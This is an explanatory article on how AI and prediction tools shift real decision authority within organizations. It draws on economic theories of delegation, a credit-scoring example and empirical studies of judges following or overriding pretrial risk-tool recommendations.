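# How AI adoption changes who decides within organizations: the empirical evidence

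## What is a decision right, and where can it go when an organization adopts AI?

A decision right is the recognised power within an organization to make a given kind of decision. For example, a bank authorises some employees to approve loans up to a certain sum, a hospital allows some of its staff to prescribe drugs, and a court system leaves the choice between bail and detention to a judge. Many organizations now use artificial intelligence (AI) in such decisions. Older systems are prediction tools, which produce an answer to one fixed question about a case, usually as a score, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Newer systems are generative AI agents, which run on a generative model (one that produces text or code) and use software tools to plan and carry out tasks with many steps. Either kind can change who effectively decides while the organization chart stays the same.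 Economists had studied differences between the organization chart and who decides in practice for decades before organizations began using AI this way, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

### One loan application

In a hypothetical example, a woman applies to a bank for a consumer loan. Software combines the answers on her form with her credit history and gives her a score of 612, where a higher score means a safer borrower. The bank lends at 620 and above, so the screen shows "decline". Because 612 is close to the cutoff, the software also sends the file to a loan officer. He reads it for a few minutes, sees nothing that would change the result, and signs the refusal.

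The officer signed the decision, but other people helped shape it. Someone at the bank's headquarters set the cutoff at 620. If that person had chosen 610, the same file would have reached the officer with "approve" on the screen. Someone else, perhaps at another company, chose how many points an applicant should earn for a long spell with one employer.

A real version of this puzzle reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in a German dispute, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells credit information. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added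 that the lenders made the actual decisions. The lenders could not explain the score either, because they did not have the weights. The German court that referred the case thought the score normally determined whether and how a lender would contract with the person.

The Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, this conclusion depends on the factual finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On that reasoning, the same score might not count as the decision if the lender often departed from it. The ruling therefore depended on how lenders used the score, regardless of their contracts with SCHUFA.

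### Formal authority and real authority

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. They add that the holder has power only if the decision will take effect. Someone may hold the right on paper while another person's choice is the one that takes effect. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, as assigned by the rules or the organization chart. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right. In their example of a large company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

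Why would a superior with every right to refuse approve what a subordinate puts in front of her? Aghion and Tirole answer with a small model. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one of them is bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost that rises the harder she looks. The subordinate learns it with probability e. Her favourite project would bring her a profit B. If he picks his own favourite instead, she can expect only a fraction α of that profit, and α measures how far their aims agree. Her expected payoff, before the cost of looking, is then

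E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The first term covers the case in which she is informed and chooses for herself. The second covers the case in which he is informed and she is not. She then approves his proposal because it is worth αB on average, while doing nothing would earn her zero and choosing blindly would probably lose her money. He has real authority in exactly these cases, although she could overrule him at any time.

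In the same model, the superior's gain from being informed is (1 − αe) × B, and she investigates until this gain no longer justifies a little more effort. With B = 100 and α = 0.8, being informed is worth 60 to her if the subordinate is informed half the time, but only 28 if he is informed nine times in ten. She therefore has less reason to check a better-informed subordinate, and real authority passes to him without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole find the same effect when the superior oversees too many people or the decision is urgent, because investigating is then harder for her. They distinguish this from the case of a superior who could easily find out but leaves minor matters alone so that her staff keep showing initiative. Both cases look like the same run of approvals from outside, which is one reason real authority is hard to measure.

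A prediction tool can play the subordinate's role. A loan officer who knows little about an applicant beyond her score can refuse to follow it, but he has only a guess to use instead. The more accurate he believes the tool is, and the longer his queue, the less reason he has to investigate the applicant himself.

The classic theories of delegation apply only partly to AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which models delegation to AI mathematically, notes that these theories largely predate modern AI and do not consider organizations in which a model is one of the decision-makers. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate works harder when he has more freedom and likes projects that help his career. A scorecard does neither, so the part of the theory about initiative applies, if at all, to the people who build and sell the tool. The part about information applies well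 to AI. Agreement between the aims of superior and subordinate corresponds to how closely what the tool predicts matches what the bank wants.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the argument from systems that score options to systems that also propose them and frame the trade-offs between them. Such a system can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. In terms of the model, the manager now depends on the system to know which projects exist, as well as what they are worth.

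### Four steps in a decision

The question "Who decided?" has no single answer, partly because a decision has several parts. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split it into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring how the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

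They argue that organizations give management and control to different people when those who make important decisions bear little of the financial result. A loan officer does not lose his own money when a borrower defaults, so someone else approves or reviews his loans. In a small firm, an owner who has the necessary knowledge and bears the risk can sensibly handle both management and control.

AI can take over one of these steps and leave the others where they were:

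| Step | Officer works without a model | Model recommends, officer signs | Fully automatic decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Officer forms a view and proposes it | Software proposes "decline" | Software produces the result |
| Ratification | Manager approves | Officer signs | Nobody, for this case; management approved the rule earlier |
| Implementation | Staff send the letter | Staff send the letter | Software sends the letter |
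| Monitoring | Managers review the officer's loans | Managers review loans and departures from the model | Managers compare default rates across score ranges |

In the middle column, the officer keeps his title but now ratifies proposals instead of making them. Fama and Jensen treat ratification as a check on the proposer, but it works as a check only if the ratifier has knowledge of his own. Without it, he is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, sets a standard that is usable here: human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or escalate it. An officer who has four minutes to review a number he cannot break down does not meet this standard.

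In the right-hand column, managers now ratify a rule instead of each case. They approve a threshold once, and it then determines the outcome of thousands of applications they never see.

### Score, threshold, recommendation, override

In the invented loan, 612 is a score, and the "decline" on the screen is a recommendation, meaning a proposed decision. The bank needs a threshold to turn a score into a recommendation. The threshold is the score at which the recommended or automatic decision changes, and here it is 620.

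People make choices at every point along this path. The credit card examination manual of the US deposit insurer and bank supervisor (FDIC, 2024) describes the work in a chapter from March 2007. The modeller starts with a sample, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants, and has to make assumptions about how the rejected applicants would have paid. Banks differ over what makes an account "bad", and the definition they use for scoring need not match the one they use for writing off losses. The modeller then reduces what may be hundreds of characteristics to a few that predict repayment, such as current debt or time with the present employer, and gives each possible answer a number of points, which are added up to produce the score.

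Management separately chooses the threshold, which the FDIC calls the cut-off score. Managers weigh the revenue from approving more people against the cost of more bad accounts. If they want the loan book to grow, they can lower the cut-off and accept the extra losses. The applicant who scored 612 might then get her loan, even though neither her circumstances nor the model has changed.

An escalation rule determines which cases go to a person, or to a more senior person. Some banks use what the FDIC calls a cut-off band, a range of scores within which a person gives the application an additional review. If the band in the example runs from 600 to 640, an officer reviews the application of the woman who scored 612 but not that of a man who scored 590.

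An override is a final decision that departs from the system's recommendation, as when the officer approves her loan even though the system recommended "decline". The override rate is the share of recommendations that people override, and it is hard to interpret without its denominator. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 applications, officers review the 100 that fall in the band, and they override the recommendation in 10 of those. The override rate is then 10 percent of the applications officers reviewed, or 1 percent of all applications.

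The rules around an override matter as much as the right to make one. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends how to allocate work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations become default assignments, and an employee who wants to change one must justify the change. The software and its accuracy are the same in both, but people short of time will tend to accept a default they would have to argue against.

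### Where the right can go

Jensen and Meckling explain why decision rights move. A decision goes better when the person making it has the relevant knowledge, which can mean moving the knowledge to whoever holds the right or moving the right to whoever has the knowledge. In a market, rights move by sale. Inside a firm they usually cannot, since a machine operator may run the machine but may not sell it and keep the money, so managers have to reassign rights. Whether it is better to move the knowledge or the right depends on how easily the knowledge can be passed on. Experience is hard to pass on, while the results of statistical work on basic data are likely to be easy to pass on.

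A credit score is such a result, since headquarters can read it as easily as the branch can. A loan officer's impression from an interview is harder to pass on because it is soft information, meaning knowledge about a case that is hard to record as data. (Aghion and Tirole use the phrase more narrowly, for information that the other party cannot verify.) So Jensen and Meckling's reasoning suggests that a prediction tool weakens the case for deciding locally where the score captures most of what matters, but not where soft information still counts for a lot. Only field evidence can show how far any decision right has moved. A right can end up in any of four places.

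The decision right can stay with front-line staff. The officer treats the score as one more fact in the file and decides as before, perhaps better. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes between letting the worker who does the task act on the AI's output and sending that output to a supervisor with formal authority. It argues that access to expert knowledge could flatten a hierarchy, but only if someone redistributes the authority to use that knowledge. It also cites a reason for managers to keep a decision with people even when the AI is more accurate, which is that staff who expect the system to decide have less incentive to develop their own judgement.

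The decision right can also move up to headquarters. The OCC, the regulator of US national banks, describes credit card lending as a highly automated, high-volume activity in which a risk management function monitors the loans and changes the underwriting standards when needed. At such a lender, the risk managers hold the substantive discussion about whom to lend to, and they look at default rates rather than individual applicants.

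Real authority can also move to designers and vendors. The FDIC warns that vendors of scoring models are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas and assumptions, and that some banks have relied on a vendor's general acceptance in the industry instead of doing their own review. The bank's management is still responsible for validating the model, which means testing whether it ranks borrowers correctly. The bank therefore keeps formal authority while the vendor holds part of the real authority, as happened with OQ's lender and SCHUFA. An upstream shift is the movement of real authority from those who handle cases to those who design, sell or configure the system, including staff at the bank's own headquarters if they configure the model or set its threshold.

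Finally, the system can exercise the right with no person deciding individual cases. European data protection law gives the example of an online credit application refused automatically, without any human intervention. Such a system may still be supervised through what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards. Stepping in takes effort, so the superior does it only when the loss from leaving things alone is large. A bank that audits automatic refusals every quarter supervises its system this way, and it will tend to let small errors pass.

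All four outcomes can occur at one bank. In the invented loan example, the officer keeps some discretion between 600 and 640, headquarters controls the threshold, an outside firm may control the weights, and the software automatically rejects applicants below 600. "AI took the decision away from the loan officer" could describe any combination of these, and who should answer for a mistake depends on the combination.

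### A stronger claim

The bank keeps control of its aims in all four cases. Even the automatic refusal at 590 applies a policy managers chose, for a business they chose to be in, and they can change the threshold next quarter. Drift of organizational agency is the larger claim that AI systems, rather than people, increasingly determine an organization's aims, options and actions. Neither a high rate of automatic decisions nor an officer who signs whatever the screen shows establishes this, because in both cases other people may hold the authority the officer has lost.

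*Behavioural feasible set* identifies a premise of older theories, which accept that delegation is imperfect but assume that the organization ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. The drift claim implies that this premise is weakening, which raises the question of whether organizations can take back decisions they have given to AI systems. For the bank, evidence of drift would have to come from above the loan desk, for example from a board that approves the thresholds, new products and growth targets a system proposes, quarter after quarter, because nobody present has an independent view of any of them.

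## How can researchers tell who really decides?

An organization that uses a prediction tool can usually look up what the tool recommended and what a staff member then decided. The simplest measure from these records is the override rate, which is how often staff depart from the recommendation. Staff who rarely override may be deferring to the tool or reaching the same answers on their own, so a low rate doesn't prove that the tool makes the decisions. The rate at which users approve a generative AI agent's actions is ambiguous in the same way.

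### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two offices of one agency, North and South, each handle 1,000 cases with the same tool, and staff in each override 30 of its recommendations. Without the tool, staff at North would have made decisions that differed from its recommendations in 150 cases, and staff at South in only 30.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would have agreed with the tool anyway | 850 | 970 |
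| Staff would have differed but gave way | 120 | 0 |
| Staff would have differed and overrode | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Deference rate | 80% | 0% |

The deference rate in the last row is

cases in which the person would have decided differently but followed the recommendation ÷ all cases in which the person would have decided differently.

The deference rate is 80 percent at North (120 ÷ 150) and zero at South (0 ÷ 30). When the tool and the staff disagree, the tool usually prevails at North and never does at South, even though the two override rates are the same. The deference rate should also be reported with its denominator, the number of cases in which staff would have differed from the tool. If staff would have differed in only five of 1,000 cases and gave way in all five, the rate would be 100 percent, but the tool would have changed only 0.5 percent of decisions, compared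 with 12 percent at North.

Laboratory researchers use almost the same measure. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls it the switch fraction and distinguishes it from the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure of trust, because agreement also includes cases where the person and the AI had the same answer from the start.

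A recommendation can also push people away. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sorts decisions into four types. An always aligned decision matches the recommendation whether or not the person sees it, and a never aligned decision differs either way. A yielding decision matches only if the person sees the recommendation, and a contrarian decision matches only if the person does not. The deference rate is the number of yielding decisions divided by the total number of yielding and never aligned decisions. The table for North and South assumes that no decisions are contrarian. This assumption has some experimental support. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants whose first answer matched the AI's almost never moved away from it, though professionals who resent a tool might behave differently.

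### Recovering the unaided decision

The number 150 at North is invented, and no real log contains it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that researchers can rerun a model on an old file, but once the loan officer has decided with the tool's help, nobody can observe how he would have decided the same case without it. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the missing decision.

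| Design | What stands in for the unaided decision | What researchers can estimate | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random provision | Similar cases decided without the recommendation | Average effect over all cases in the trial | Which individual decisions changed |
| Cut-off | Cases just across the line, where no recommendation appears | Effect on cases near the line | Effect on cases far from it |
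| Staggered adoption | Offices still waiting for the tool | Average effect of everything that arrives with the tool | The tool's own share of that effect |
| Judgement recorded first | The same person's earlier answer | Deference rate, case by case | How people defer when the advice comes at once |

**Random provision.** *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of a risk-assessment tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scored the risk that an arrested person would miss court or commit a new crime, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. Court employees calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even.

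*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in interim data from this trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the printout and 24.5 percent with it. The gap of 5.6 percentage points equals the share of yielding decisions minus the share of contrarian ones. If the judge was never contrarian, the deference rate was 5.6 ÷ 30.1, or about 19 percent, with a range of roughly 6 to 32 percent from sampling error alone. If some decisions were contrarian, the rate was higher, and these two percentages are consistent with a rate as high as 100 percent.

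Averages can hide changes to individual decisions when those changes go in opposite directions. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, evaluators made treatment decisions for lung and liver cancer patients with and without AI assistance. Most group-level tests found no significant influence, yet evaluators changed 57 percent of the lung cancer decisions and 47 percent of the liver cancer decisions. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who judge the same case twice do not always make the same decision.

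A trial like the one in Dane County also assumes that seeing the tool in one case does not affect how a judge decides later cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* drops this assumption. A judge who has read hundreds of printouts may have learned to weigh cases as the tool does. Her rulings in the odd-numbered cases, which she decides without the tool, would then not show how she decided before it arrived, and the trial would understate the tool's influence.

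Researchers can also randomize what the recommendation contains. Several plausible models can give the same applicant different scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, measures how much the chance of a favourable decision changes when an admissions reader sees one of these scores instead of another. This directly tests whether the tool's output affects the decision, but it does not show what the reader would have decided without a score.

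Researchers can compare decisions on either side of a cut-off. From June 2011, judges in Kentucky received a recommendation not to set money bail if a defendant's predicted risk was low or moderate, and no such recommendation if it was high. Defendants just above and just below the line between moderate and high are nearly alike, so a sudden change in decisions there must come from something that changes at the line. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that the risk label also changed there, from "moderate" to "high". To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the label, Albright compared the jump in decisions after June 2011 with the jump before it, when judges saw the labels but received no recommendations.

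Even this estimate was an upper bound, because the new policy also required judges to consider the predicted risk. Some judges may have ignored it before, so part of the change could come from the prediction instead of the recommendation. Albright estimated that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the policy, and narrowed the estimate accordingly.

If a bank introduces a tool branch by branch, the branches still waiting show roughly how decisions would have developed without it. This design, called staggered adoption, captures the gradual learning that can spoil a case-by-case trial, because a whole branch changes at once. However, it can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything introduced with it, such as training or new targets. It also assumes that early and late branches would have changed in similar ways without the tool. If headquarters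 sends the tool first to branches where losses are rising, the comparison will be misleading.

Researchers can distinguish reliance on an AI from mere agreement with it by recording people's judgements before they see its answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eight of them entered a provisional diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer, and the other eleven saw it from the start. The final diagnoses of the eight matched the AI's on 89 percent of findings, but most findings are absent in most animals, so they had mostly agreed with the AI before seeing its answer. Where their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they changed it only about 5 percent of the time. Of their 70 revisions, 65 moved towards the AI.

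However, asking people for their own answer first seems to change their behaviour. When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who had already answered reported it 65 percent of the time, against 71 percent for those who saw the AI's answer at once. That difference is small and based on few people, but another result from the same study supports it. The software showed its confidence figure whether or not it reached 60 percent, but displayed a red flag only when it did. At that threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points among those who saw the flag at once, and by 11 points among those who had answered first. Studies that ask for an answer first therefore probably underestimate deference in workplaces where the recommendation is already on the screen when someone opens the file.

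### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers can study deference from decisions alone, but to study whether those decisions were good they also need outcomes, many of which do not exist. If a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether he would have reoffended if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem, in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

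D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when the officer had refused someone the model would have approved. Officers who override a model likewise find out eventually whether they were wrong to lend against a "decline", but not whether they were wrong to refuse against an "approve".

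Filling in missing outcomes with the outcomes of similar people is risky. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the difficulty grows when the decision-maker sees information the data do not record. Two defendants may look identical in the data, but the judge may have detained one because of something said in the courtroom.

Random assignment of cases helps because it gives strict and lenient judges comparable defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use this in a city where bail judges were assigned almost at random. Suppose three hypothetical judges handle defendants below some risk score. The first releases 70 percent of them, and 10 percent of those released miss court or are arrested again. The other two release 80 and 90 percent, with failure rates of 12 and 14 percent.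 Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16 percent, which estimates the failure rate if the court followed a tool that released the whole group.

The estimate is only as accurate as the extrapolation, which is most reliable when some judges already release nearly everyone. But researchers would learn far less without it. Angelova and colleagues also tried assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, without using the assignment of judges. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

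Randomizing which cases come with the tool's recommendation also lets researchers measure how the tool changes the number of needless detentions. Suppose a trial has 1,000 defendants in each group. With the tool, the judge releases 600 people who stay out of trouble, and without it, 580. Because the groups were assigned at random, both contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so the judge detained about 20 fewer of them needlessly with the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this difference can be estimated even though researchers cannot know the total number of needless detentions in either group. The proof assumes that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption could fail if the judge told defendants what the tool recommended.

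### Overriding and overriding well

Studies often conflate whether people override an AI tool with whether their overrides improve outcomes. These are separate questions, because a person can have real authority and use it badly. If a loan officer's overrides lead to more defaults, that is a reason to doubt his judgement, but it is also evidence that he, not the tool, decided those cases.

Laboratory measures separate how often people switch to an AI's answer from whether they were right to switch. As *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes, a measure based on switching compares decisions only with the AI's advice, so it needs no correct answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses two measures that do need one. Over-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who at first disagreed with the AI switches to its wrong answer, and under-reliance is the share in which such a person refuses to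 switch to its correct answer. The 80 percent deference rate among staff at North could reflect good sense or over-reliance, depending on how often the tool was right in those 150 cases.

Even with complete outcomes, a raw comparison of overrides with recommendations can mislead. A judge may override the tool because she ranks defendants differently, or because she accepts its ranking but wants to release fewer people. In the second case, releasing fewer people will probably reduce misconduct among those she releases, even if she is no better than the tool at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore hold the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 70 percent of defendants, they compare her results with those of releasing the 70 percent whom the tool scores as safest. They also found that judges who beat the algorithm on this test overrode it about as often as those who did not, so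 a judge's override rate doesn't show how good her overrides are.

### What logs leave out

All the designs above reduce a case to a recommendation and a decision. Ethnographers, who watch people at work and talk to them, can see what happened in between. Albright cites ethnographic studies by Christin (2017) and Pruss (2023) that find a "decoupling" between how organizations expect staff to use algorithms and how staff use them in practice. A log entry looks the same whether a judge studied the score, glanced at it after making up her mind, or never turned to that page. If a clerk changed an answer on the form until he got the recommendation he wanted, the log would record his override as agreement.

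Researchers can learn some of this by asking people about their reasoning, even in an experiment. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated their reliance on the model as low in 29 percent of the trials where they and the model agreed. Such reports may be inaccurate, since people may not know what influenced them or may prefer to think they decided for themselves.

Researchers also need to know the office procedure. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a pretrial services officer could, with a supervisor's approval, recommend overriding the tool before the judge saw the file. Officers did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A researcher who had only the tool's recommendation and the judge's ruling would credit the judge with overrides that an officer had proposed. Fieldwork can uncover such arrangements, but it usually covers too few sites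 to establish how common they are.

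## Do judges follow the recommendations of risk tools?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. Some defendants leave on a promise to return, some must check in regularly or post money, and others stay in jail. Money bail can keep a poor person in jail. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes Keith White, who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

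Judges decide within minutes whether to release a defendant before trial. A pretrial risk tool predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released, and often gives a recommendation. The Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. According to the *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* by A2J Lab, which ran the trial, scientists funded by Arnold Ventures built the tool from past data and left out race and gender. The tool produces a six-level score for missing court, another for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A separate formula turns these into the recommendation. Kentucky's tool in 2011 was a checklist worth up to 24 points. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and reported only whether the total was "low", "moderate" or "high".

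Risk tools are now common in the United States. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that twelve jurisdictions had pretrial tools at the turn of the century, and that by 2022 eleven states used them statewide and 228 counties in other states used them too. Some states also use risk tools at sentencing to suggest who could safely avoid prison.

Judges keep formal authority in all the courts discussed here. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's courts, notes that states have made sentencing tools advisory, so judges may depart from them. The usual argument for allowing this is that a judge may have relevant information that the tool lacks, and can correct its mistakes. An advisory score can still matter enough for a defendant to contest it. *Assessing Risk* recounts that a defendant named Loomis argued that a private company's secret scoring method denied him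 due process, because he could not find out what had influenced his sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6 and the risk tool's recommendation. The report also contained details that the tool did not use, such as the exact charges, whether the defendant had a telephone, and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

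The tool recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases, and 54 percent of those defendants went free. Of the defendants it recommended releasing, 12 percent stayed in jail. The overall override rate was 18 percent, split roughly evenly between the two kinds of override because the tool recommended release far more often than detention.

These rates depend partly on whether defendants could pay bail, because the researchers counted those who could not as detained. If the tool recommended release and the judge set money bail, the case counted as agreement when the defendant paid and as an override when he could not.

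Judges often overrode the tool, but it still influenced them. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold between scores of 5 and 6, where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Some of the drop may come from the higher score itself rather than the recommendation.

The overrides mostly made decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues used the comparison described earlier, which holds each judge's release rate fixed. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants (the share who missed court or were arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random, but this estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 40 percent to nearly all judges.

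Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9 to 14.7 percent, because the judges chose so poorly on average whom to release. But the number who committed misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been released.

Judges' goals other than reducing misconduct are unlikely to explain the main result. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, but they may care more about violent crime than about missed hearings, or may treat some groups more gently. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct, for misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges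 did worse than the tool.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. Chance alone does not explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the successful ones with confidence. Angelova and colleagues therefore put judges with at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool in a weaker group, and everyone else in a stronger group. The stronger group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool, so comparing the groups may understate how the best judges differ from the rest.

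The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation, a law degree and prior work as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, though this estimate is imprecise.

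The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the tool did not have. To test this, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered improved their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

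Some of their mistakes were visible in the reports. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely than stronger judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though such charges did predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often at the same risk score, and did particularly badly in those cases. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

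Weaker judges also became stricter after someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid event, because the change did not detectably reduce misconduct. Another possible reason, which Albright suggests, is that a notorious crime increases public scrutiny and makes any later mistake more damaging to a judge. If so, some decisions that look like poor prediction may be judges' attempts to protect themselves.

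The evidence that a gap exists between the groups is stronger than the evidence about what explains it. No experiment has shown that weaker judges would improve if they adopted the stronger judges' habits. Because the groups override at similar rates, a court that told all its judges to override less would also restrain the minority who improve on the tool.

### The same scores with a new recommendation

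Judges in the mid-Atlantic city received the score and the recommendation together, so their effects are hard to separate. This is easier in Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk levels when a June 2011 reform began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

Before the reform, judges released 32 percent of defendants without money bail. The legislature chose a cutoff that made this the recommendation for 90 percent. A judge could still set money bail by giving the court officer a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk."

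Albright found that the share of decisions without money bail rose by about half for low- and moderate-risk defendants, up 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31 percent. The share rose at every risk score from 0 to 13, by 10 to 20 percentage points. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

Kentucky judges still set money bail in roughly half the cases where the state recommended against it. Without the recommendation, they would have set it for about 69 percent of these defendants. They changed their decision for about 15 percent of the defendants, so they deferred to the recommendation in about 22 percent (15 ÷ 69) of the cases where it conflicted with what they would have done. The comparable estimate for Dane County was 19 percent. Both estimates assume that no recommendation led a judge to do the opposite. The Kentucky estimate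 also includes some judges who began using the risk levels only when the reform required it.

Albright's narrower estimate avoids most of that second problem because it is limited to defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Before the reform, those just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. After the reform, the gap was 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2 points. Adjusted for earlier use of the risk levels, Albright's estimate is 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is an increase of 30 to 40 percent for marginal cases, since 16 percent of defendants just above the line avoided money bail.

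### Does a recommendation protect the judge?

Albright explains the effect by who takes the blame for a mistake. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, whereas a needless detention stays hidden. In her model, the judge sets money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of a visible mistake > chance that bail leads to detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone.

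Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, and a visible mistake causes the judge 10 units of trouble. Releasing him without money bail then carries 2 units of expected trouble. If money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping him in jail, and detaining someone causes the judge 3 units of trouble, setting bail carries 1.5 units, so she sets it. Now suppose the state recommends release. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation, which reduces the trouble from the mistake to 6 units. The expected trouble from release falls to 1.2 units, so she releases him, even though her estimate of the danger has not changed.

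Under this model, a recommendation that only conveyed information should have changed nothing in Kentucky, because judges already had the risk levels on which it was based. If it reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, releases should have increased only for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and they did. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges would have known without the tool that these defendants were low risk, yet the share of decisions without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points for them too.

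The results are strong evidence against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges, but they don't establish that liability is the reason. Judges may have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. They may also have learned from the recommendation how much risk the state was willing to tolerate, which a label such as "moderate" did not reveal. Albright calls her findings consistent with the liability explanation but does not claim to have measured liability directly.

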